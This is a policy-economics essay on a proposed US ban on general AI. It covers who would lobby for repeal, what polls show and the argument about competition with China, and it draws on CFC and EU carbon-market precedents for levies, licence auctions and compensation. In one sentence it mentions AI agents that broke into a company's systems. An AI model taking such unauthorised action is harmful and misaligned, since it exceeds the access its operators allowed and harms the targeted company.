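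Lobbying records, the obvious place to look for early signs, have large gaps. American lobbyists must report which bills they worked on, but not which side they took. A company that lobbies through its own staff does not have to register if it spends less than about $16,000 in a quarter. The reports also come out late. Sanders introduced his bill a week before the end of the third quarter, so most of the lobbying on it in 2026 will first appear in reports due in January 2027.

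## Who would press to lift the ban, and how strong would they be?

A ban on general AI would shut some of the world's richest companies out of a market they want. Earlier restrictions usually fell on industries that were small at first, such as margarine and cable television. Uber, which had far more money, got its way in most cities. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI labs use, took in $89 billion from data centres in the quarter to July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). That is nearly 17 times what all industries together reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025.

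Tool-AI firms would therefore probably be the weaker side in the first years of a ban, but could become the stronger one later if the excluded companies found other ways to make money.

### Companies that need better models

Two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5 percent and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributed the fall to investors' fear that Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centres.

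If a crackdown would cost those companies $10 trillion, a fall of $2.5 trillion means investors thought it 25 percentage points more likely than the day before. If it would cost $25 trillion, they thought it ten points more likely. This is only a rough guide to what a ban would cost, because investors were also worried about slower construction of data centres, which could happen without a ban.

Shareholders in companies building general AI would fight hardest before a ban passed. Afterwards many would sell at a loss, and the gains from repeal would go to whoever had bought their shares at the lower price. This reverses Tullock's transitional gains trap, in which people who buy an asset after a law has raised its price would lose from repeal. The new shareholders would want repeal, but they couldn't tell Congress that the law had ruined them.

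The labs would have trouble presenting a united position. The Los Angeles Times reported that several of their employees endorsed the superintelligence bill from Sanders and Casar, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, called a ban on developing superintelligence "a positive change for the foreseeable future". A lab that asked for repeal would have to answer employees like these, as well as its own executives' warnings. It would need something new to show Congress, such as a method of control that outside evaluators had tested. Meta would have less to explain, since Mark Zuckerberg has said that labs don't need to slow down.

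Nvidia's position has been clearer than the labs'. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the United States should develop AI "as fast as we can", according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He thought companies should hold back products they weren't confident in, but said, "We don't need any new laws", according to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. Huang resigned on 12 November. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, has the same commercial interest but perhaps not his access to politicians; he had attended two summits between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, that year.

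A ban would not destroy Nvidia's business, because tool AI needs chips too. If a third of its data-centre sales depended on training models that the ban would prohibit, Nvidia would lose about $30 billion of revenue a quarter and keep $59 billion. It might accept that loss if sales to tool firms were growing quickly. It would have more reason to fight a ban that officials enforced by controlling chips, because limits on how many chips each customer could buy could also reduce its sales to makers of harmless tools. The AI researcher Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, thinks that any effort to stop AI has to target chips.

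Data-centre companies would be under more immediate pressure because they borrow heavily to build. Say one of them has revenue of 100, of which 40 comes from training that the ban would stop, and costs of 80 that it can't cut. Its revenue drops to 60 and it loses 20 a year. If demand for tool AI then grows by 20 percent a year, revenue reaches 72 after one year and 86 after two. Assuming its lenders tolerated the losses, the company would lobby hard for those two years and then have much less reason to, because it would be profitable again.

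Praveen Agrawal, who runs the lender OakNorth in India, said in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) that capacity already under construction should keep AI advancing through 2028. If he is right about how much is being built, a ban in 2027 would leave many of these companies with half-finished buildings and no tenants.

### Generals, patients and employers

Some of the pressure for repeal would come from people who wanted to use general AI, including defence agencies, which already buy from the labs. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Military officials would have a strong reason to oppose a ban if they thought another country was building general AI for its own forces, and legislators would find them harder to dismiss than a company that wanted higher profits.

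But the military might be satisfied with an exemption, which would let it have general AI while no one else in the country did. It might even prefer that to repeal. Under an exemption, at least one lab would also be paid to keep its research team together. That lab would be the best prepared if Congress later reconsidered the civilian ban, and it would want the ban lifted once it was confident of winning the market.

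Patients could make the most moving case for repeal. The day after the 2026 elections, Representative Ansari posted on X calling for a ban on superintelligence. A user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Nobody has verified his account, and one unknown person's reply is weak evidence of what patient groups want.

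AIDS activists are a better precedent for patients changing policy. In October 1988 they surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and that month the agency announced quicker procedures for drugs that treat life-threatening illnesses. The activists could name the drugs they wanted, whereas patients opposing a ban on general AI would be asking for treatments nobody had discovered, and programs like AlphaFold would still be legal. Patients would have a stronger case if a foreign general AI designed a drug that worked, but Congress could let them import the drug without allowing the AI.

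Businesses that buy AI would want repeal if general AI could cut their costs, and would want it more urgently if a foreign competitor were already using it. The US Chamber of Commerce, most of whose members buy AI rather than sell it, would be a natural choice to lead a campaign for repeal. In 2025 it supported a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. But its members would have to be careful about the reasons they gave, because many of the savings would come from employing fewer people, and NDTV cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers.

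### Professions, unions and publishers

Tool-AI firms would have allies in defending the ban. Licensed professions might be the most reliable, because a tool that needs a professional to direct it protects the professional's job as well as the toolmaker's sales. Illinois adopted a small version of this arrangement in August 2025, when it prohibited AI from providing therapy but let licensed therapists use it for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records. The state's association of social workers supported the law with a sound argument about protecting vulnerable patients, though its members also stood to gain.

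Lawyers and companies that sell contract-checking software could easily form a similar alliance. Lawyers would be less loyal to it if tools alone began to take much of their work. They might then ask for limits on the tools, which would make the software companies their opponents.

Unions are already pushing for that kind of limit. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed bills in California to require a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks. The legislature passed one in 2023 and another in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A self-driving truck is tool AI by Aguirre's definition, so the union would probably support a ban on general AI and keep campaigning against one of the tools the ban allows.

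Publishers would be more divided. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles, while News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI. A publisher that expected general AI to take its readers would have reason to defend the ban, but one that earned large fees from a lab might want the lab to grow.

### What voters want

Late in 2026, polls showed strong support for restrictions on advanced AI, but the size of the majority depended on the question.

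In September the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. Overall, 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, and 63 percent of Republicans were in favour, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A Politico poll that month asked people to choose between pausing more advanced models and continuing to develop them. The pause led by a smaller margin, 48 percent to 31, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most preferred to slow it down, and most thought it could lead to medical breakthroughs.

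These answers are compatible, since a person can want to prohibit superintelligence and still want better AI. But they suggest that the public would support a tool-only regime more firmly if tools kept improving. If a ban froze all AI at its 2026 level, some of the 68 percent might soon stop supporting it.

Some of the support predates that summer's accidents. In September 2023, 63 percent of voters thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

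People's reasons could matter more than the percentages. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If researchers learned to control general AI, people worried about extinction might relax, but those worried about jobs would have no reason to, because a perfectly obedient general AI could still take their jobs. Tool firms could therefore keep much of the public on their side after the original safety argument no longer applied, provided they talked about employment. In an Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so of protecting workers,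 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

It is less clear how many people would vote on the issue. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. Voters were more decisive about data centres themselves, siding against them in 44 of the 45 local and state questions with complete counts, although 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Many of these voters were worried about noise and electricity bills. They might help to pass a ban on general AI and then lose interest in it, especially if data centres for tool AI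 were built in the same places.

A successful ban could also make people less worried. In 2026 they could read about AI agents that had broken into a company's systems. After ten years without such news, a voter might reasonably conclude either that the ban was working or that it had never been necessary. This would weaken public support, but the ban's defenders would not need much of it, because the ban would stay in place unless Congress acted to repeal it.

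### If China doesn't stop

The strongest argument for repeal might be that China was building general AI anyway. If a rival government gained a decisive military or economic advantage, the ban would have left Americans exposed to the same dangerous technology with less influence over its use. Trump has made a similar argument, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". His administration's order on AI rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, 2026).

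Companies would use this argument whether or not it was true. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the 2026 elections the AI industry was already saying that 50 different sets of state rules would give China an edge. A national ban would be a far greater handicap than inconsistent state laws, so legislators would have to judge the claim by the evidence about China rather than by how often they heard it.

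The public's response to the argument about competition with China again depends on how pollsters word the question. Most people in the CBS survey thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In the Associated Press poll, where respondents rated several priorities separately, slightly under half rated competition with China as highly important, far fewer than said the same of human control. In the 2023 poll that Vox reported, a majority rejected each of five versions of the argument that it would be better for America to have superintelligence than for China to have it. A campaign for repeal would probably need a visible Chinese advance to persuade people who had supported the ban.

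The usual reply is that an international agreement could stop both countries. According to the Orlando Advocate, the Sanders and Casar bill would make this American policy, along with export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. That policy would make the ban worse for Nvidia, because the company would lose customers for training chips at home and could not make up the loss by selling more of them in China. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Congress might restrict exports of AI chips even before the new members take their seats.

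No such agreement was close in late 2026. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and neither limits what anyone may build. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

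An agreement with China that did prohibit general AI would help protect the American ban. It would counter the claim that China was racing ahead, and it would make repeal less attractive, since lifting the ban would free China to build general AI too. Tool firms would then have a commercial reason to support the treaty. But each government would need to be able to check that the other was complying. A credible report of a secret Chinese project could quickly revive the case for repeal, and companies that wanted repeal would have reason to publicise weak reports too.

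Without an agreement, companies could also move their work abroad. The Center for AI Safety expects even a nationwide ban on data centres to push construction into other countries. Labs that moved their research would have fewer American employees and less influence with Congress, but each success overseas would make the United States seem to be giving up more by keeping the ban.

### How the excluded industry could shrink

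The companies that wanted repeal would be strongest when the ban began. If 15 percent of a lab's researchers left each year and it hired no replacements, fewer than 200 out of 1,000 would remain after ten years. The lab might by then be making good money from tools, and its data centres would be serving customers who didn't need general AI. Some companies that would have opposed the ban would never be founded. Anthropic, for example, started in 2021. If Congress had banned general AI in 2020, its founders might have stayed in other jobs, and nobody would have counted them among the people the ban hurt.

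How quickly this happened would affect how long the ban lasted. Suppose repeal would at first be worth $600 billion to the excluded companies, while keeping the ban would be worth $20 billion to its defenders, and the defenders' stake grows by 15 percent a year. The next table shows how many years the defenders would take to catch up, and how many to reach a third of the other side's stake. A third may be enough, since 41 senators can block repeal.

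| Yearly fall in the value of repeal | Defenders reach a third | Defenders draw level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 years | 24.3 years |
| 5% | 12.1 years | 17.8 years |
| 20% | 6.3 years | 9.4 years |

The starting figures are invented, and lobbying power doesn't rise in exact proportion to money. But even with a thirtyfold disadvantage, the ban's defenders could catch up within ten years if their opponents switched quickly to tool AI. Otherwise, the ban would have to survive several more elections before they caught up.

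Google, Microsoft and Amazon have other businesses, so they would stay rich whatever happened to general AI. Their wealth would help the campaign for repeal only if they still expected to profit from lifting the ban, and they have other laws to spend their lobbying money on. General AI might also become cheaper to build as researchers found more efficient methods. New companies might then want to enter the market, even if the old ones had given up. Cheaper methods would also make the ban harder to enforce, and a ban that others could easily break would be worth much less to the firms it protected.

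A ban would probably be short-lived if the United States adopted it alone after a frightening accident, while labs kept their research teams and data-centre owners had empty buildings to fill. Defence officials without an exemption and any sign of progress in China would add to the pressure for repeal. The ban would be more likely to last if other countries joined, tools kept improving, and growing demand for them filled the data centres. Voters who feared for their jobs would then have little reason to oppose it. Opponents would have their best chance of repeal in the first few years, when most of the pressure against the ban would be strongest and toolmakers would not yet have much to defend.

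## How could a ban be written so that firms gain less from prolonging it?

Legislators can partly control how much tool-AI firms gain from prolonging a ban by how they write it. In the running example, five firms together earn an extra $400 million a year because general AI is illegal. A $200 million campaign that cuts the yearly chance of repeal from 20 to 10 percent is worth $667 million to them. Legislators could reduce that gain by taxing the extra profit, auctioning the right to earn it, or letting competitors reduce it. They would still have to judge whether the ban was needed, but firms would have less reason to mislead them.

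### Taxing the extra profit

Suppose the law takes 75 percent of the extra profit, leaving the industry $100 million a year. That income is worth $333 million today if the yearly chance of repeal is 20 percent, and $500 million if it is 10 percent. A campaign that lowers the chance from 20 to 10 percent would therefore gain the industry $167 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. Each of the five firms would pay $40 million to gain $33 million.

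Any levy above 70 percent would have this effect here, but the minimum rate depends on how safe the ban already is. The table uses an assumed cost of $200 million for every campaign.

| Campaign cuts the yearly chance of repeal | Gain without a levy | Gain with a 75% levy | Levy at which the campaign breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 20% | $333 million | $83 million | 40% |
| From 20% to 10% | $667 million | $167 million | 70% |
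| From 10% to 0% | $2,000 million | $500 million | 90% |

To set the levy, officials would have to estimate what the firms would have earned without the ban. Say the firms earn $1,000 million a year and would earn $600 million if general AI were legal, so their true rent is $400 million. If they persuade officials that they would earn $800 million without the ban, the officials tax only $200 million of profit. The firms then keep $250 million of their rent, and the campaign is worth $417 million. Even an error of $27 million, about 7 percent of the true rent, would make the campaign pay for itself.

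The firms know their costs and customers far better than officials do, so they would have reason to claim that general AI would hardly have hurt them. If officials instead overestimated the harm and thought the firms would earn only $400 million without the ban, the levy would come to $450 million, more than the ban was worth to them. The firms would then have a commercial reason to seek repeal even if general AI was still dangerous.

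The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem in 1988, when it was preparing to limit ozone-damaging CFCs. It estimated that the limits could bring producers $7.2 billion in added profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. A DuPont official said the company expected no windfall.

The EPA was considering a fee to recover the windfall. In *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), Federal Trade Commission economists warned that the EPA would need to know each chemical's price, each producer's costs and a fair rate of return. They expected producers to "act strategically" to lower the fee. The EPA was dealing with five domestic producers of familiar chemicals, whereas an AI agency would have to guess how a product that nobody had built would have affected sales.

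Windfalls are hard to measure even after firms have made them. For example, CE Delft's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS* estimates that 15 industries made anywhere from €30 billion to more than €50 billion in extra profit from the European Union's carbon market from 2008 to 2019.

Governments have sometimes avoided the problem by taxing something they can observe. Tax Notes' *CRS Finds That Windfall Profit Tax on Crude Is 'No Cash Cow.'* explains that the United States introduced a tax in 1980 to recover much of the oil industry's gain from the end of price controls. The tax applied to the difference between oil's market price and an official base price. It raised $80 billion by 1988, against a forecast of $393 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*. Because companies could deduct the tax from their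 taxable income, the government's net gain was only about $38 billion.

That shortfall doesn't prove the tax failed, because oil prices were much lower than forecasters had expected, which left less windfall to tax. But an AI agency would have no obvious base price. It could use prices in a country that allowed general AI, unless the ban was worldwide.

Congress taxed ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs by the pound. The tax raised $757 million in 1993, when the base rate was $3.35 a pound, and $515 million in 1995, when the base rate was $5.35 but companies were selling much less. Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995* explains that the limits on production would have raised prices anyway, so the tax captured money that producers would otherwise have received.

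A tax on each use of tool AI would work less well, because a ban on general AI doesn't limit how many contracts a tool may check. Toolmakers would pass some of the tax on to their customers, who would then use the tools less. The CFC tax also could not capture the profits from substitutes that Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont wanted.

### Auctioning licences that expire

A tool-only regime might also limit the number of licences for some kinds of work. Suppose the five firms in the example hold the only licences to sell AI to hospitals. If the government gave the licences away, the firms would keep the whole rent. In an auction, a firm that expected a one-year licence to bring in $80 million of rent would bid up to $80 million. With enough bidders, the government would collect nearly the full $400 million for the public without having to estimate the firms' profits.

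The FTC economists recommended auctioning CFC production rights for much the same reason. They also thought auctions would lead companies to spend less on lobbying for a larger share of the rights. Some people objected that producers needed the windfall to develop substitutes. The economists replied that investors would finance a profitable substitute whether or not its maker had received a windfall.

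Auctioning permanent licences would recreate Tullock's transitional gains trap, since buyers would lose what they had paid if the ban were repealed. If licences lasted one year and could not be resold, a firm would lose at most that year's payment, and nothing if repeal took effect when its licence ran out.

But an expiry date achieves little if the same firms can count on getting the next licence. The EPA issued CFC permits every year, but existing producers and importers got them free each time. *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt, 2009) describes these permits as valuable assets that partly offset the firms' losses from the restrictions.

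Forbidding resale doesn't remove a licence's value either, because, as the FTC economists pointed out, a right nobody can sell is still worth having if it keeps competitors out. It can also stop a better company from taking over the work. Both problems would be smaller if the government auctioned licences every year and let anyone qualified bid.

Auctions work badly when there are few bidders. If only five companies could make medical tools and there were five licences, none of them would have to bid much. DuPont and Allied-Signal together held 70 percent of the American allowances for CFCs, and the economists feared that large producers would hoard permits to keep prices high. They suggested letting the EPA reassign hoarded permits, though someone would have to monitor how firms used their permits.

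Whoever receives the auction money may also come to depend on the ban. The EU sells about 57 percent of its carbon allowances, which brought in around €43 billion in 2025 (Dwyer 2026, *Q&A*). A government that earned $400 million a year from AI licences could start defending the ban too, just as New York City had its own reason to want high medallion prices. The government could avoid this by dividing the money equally among households, since about $3 a year each would give few people a reason to fight repeal.

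The EPA rejected auctions in 1988 partly because it was unsure whether the law allowed them. In *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, testimony from Congress's audit office, Hembra (1989) warned that a court might strike down an auction after it had replaced the quotas, which could put the United States in breach of the ozone treaty. He thought Congress should settle whether auctions were legal. Legislators who wanted auctions under an AI ban would do better to authorise them in the ban itself.

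### More competitors, under the same rules

Where safety doesn't require a limit on the number of toolmakers, legislators could let competition reduce the industry's extra profit. If new firms eroded that profit by 20 percent each year, the campaign would be worth about $183 million, slightly less than it costs. This approach is nearly as effective as the 75 percent levy, and officials don't need to know what anyone would have earned without the ban.

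An agency could make it easier for new firms to enter the market by charging small firms lower approval fees and requiring suppliers to let hospitals move their data to another company's tool. These measures would have less effect on the firms with the most lasting interest in the ban, such as one with a collection of scans that nobody else has.

Easy entry can also conflict with safety. In 1989 the United States had an inventory of more than 62,000 "existing" chemicals, which companies could generally make in any amount and for any use without first notifying the EPA. But the maker of a new chemical had to give the agency 90 days' notice and whatever safety information it had. Most of the possible substitutes for CFCs counted as existing chemicals, including some that nobody had ever sold. Hembra wanted the EPA to require notice before companies put existing chemicals to significant new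 uses, so that it could review those uses too.

An AI law with a grandfathering clause would create a similar gap between old and new models. Legislators could instead apply the same tests and limits to all models with the same abilities, whatever their release dates. They could also require a new review when a company sold an old model for a different purpose, such as selling an office assistant to doctors for diagnosis.

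Equal limits also have drawbacks. Hospitals might lose a tool they relied on while its maker waited for approval. EPA staff said that writing a rule on new uses of a chemical took six to eight months if all went well, and more often a year. AI companies can release several versions of a model in that time.

### Promising compensation in advance

A legislature could write into the ban how much it would pay tool-AI companies if it later repealed the law, so that they would lose less from repeal. New York and New South Wales decided what to pay their taxi owners only after a rival had arrived.

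In the example without a levy, the promised payment would have to exceed $2.8 billion before the $200 million campaign stopped being worthwhile. That is more than twice the $1.333 billion that the ban is worth to the industry. The payment has to be so large because firms that delay repeal collect another year of rent and can still expect the payment later.

Compensation would be much cheaper if the law also imposed a levy. If the levy took 50 percent of the extra profit, a promise of just over $800 million would be enough, and the levy would raise that amount in about four years.

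Industries may also press to expand a compensation scheme once it exists. Fifteen EU countries paid companies €6.9 billion in 2025 to offset indirect carbon costs, according to SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*. In December 2025 the European Commission made more industries eligible and allowed larger payments to those already covered. These payments cover a continuing cost rather than buying companies out, so they are only a loose guide to what would happen under an AI ban.

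A toolmaker would also have reason to tell tax officials that the ban was worth little to it, then tell the compensation office that repeal would ruin it. The government could make each firm declare every year how much the ban was worth to it, and use that figure to set both its tax and its compensation. A firm might still overstate the figure when it thought repeal was near and understate it at other times.

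### Disclosing who pays for evidence

Disclosure rules could make it harder for toolmakers to turn their extra profit from the ban into political influence, though the rules would not reduce that profit. Toolmakers might have to publish their grants to campaigners and name the studies they had paid for.

For example, Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns for stricter carbon rules, commissioned CE Delft's carbon-market study, according to a page about the study. This gives readers a reason to check the study's claims against other evidence, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system* provides some of that evidence, using official records to show that metals, minerals, chemicals and paper companies often received more allowances than they needed to cover their emissions.

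A company can also comply with a disclosure rule and still withhold unwelcome results. Legislators could require firms to hand over unpublished safety studies, but would need to enforce this. When the EPA asked seven American producers of ozone-depleting chemicals for test data, two had not supplied it despite repeated reminders, according to Hembra. Rules on naming donors also face legal limits. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities report their largest donors to the state.

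### Firms would lobby over these measures too

Toolmakers could lobby against the levy itself. In the example, the industry would not spend $200 million to protect the ban while it paid 75 percent. But if it could persuade Congress to cut the rate to 50 percent by spending the same amount, it would gain $333 million. Protecting the ban would also be worth $333 million at the lower rate, so the industry would then have reason to spend $200 million on that too.

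Europe's carbon market shows how persistent such lobbying can be. The EU gives some companies free allowances to keep them from moving production to countries with weaker climate rules. From 2021 to 2025, the free allowances covered about 85 percent of emissions from energy-intensive industry, according to EUROMETAL's *Brussels' precarious ETS reform juggles industry constraints with climate ambition*. Some companies profited by charging their customers for allowances they had received free.

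The EU had agreed to end free allowances by 2034. In July 2026 the Commission proposed 2038 instead, on condition that companies commit to investing in lower emissions. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* called the change one of several concessions to countries with carbon-intensive economies. In November, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on about 121 million free allowances to cushion energy-intensive industries until 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. The Commission had valued 88 million of these at around €6 billion, so all 121 million would be worth about €8 billion.

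But legislators can withhold a privilege at the start more easily than they can withdraw it later. The EU's second carbon market, due to cover transport, buildings and smaller industries from 2028, will give out no free allowances. In July 2026, ten countries, including Italy and Poland, asked the Commission to reconsider that market, but Dwyer reports that they failed.

This comparison supports the reply only weakly. The second market has not started, and the EU has already postponed it by a year. Also, unlike a steelmaker, a company that sells petrol to local drivers can't credibly threaten to move abroad.

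The American CFC quotas show that a government can sometimes take back the extra profit its limits give to firms. But the tax on CFCs began in 1990, only months after the first limits took effect in July 1989, so the producers had had little time to get used to that profit.

Legislators would have a similar opportunity when they first wrote a ban on general AI. Toolmakers would not yet have earned any rent from the ban, and no investor would have bought their shares at a price that included that rent. Frontier labs would have far more money for lobbying than toolmakers, but little reason to oppose a levy on toolmakers unless they already expected to make their own money from tools.
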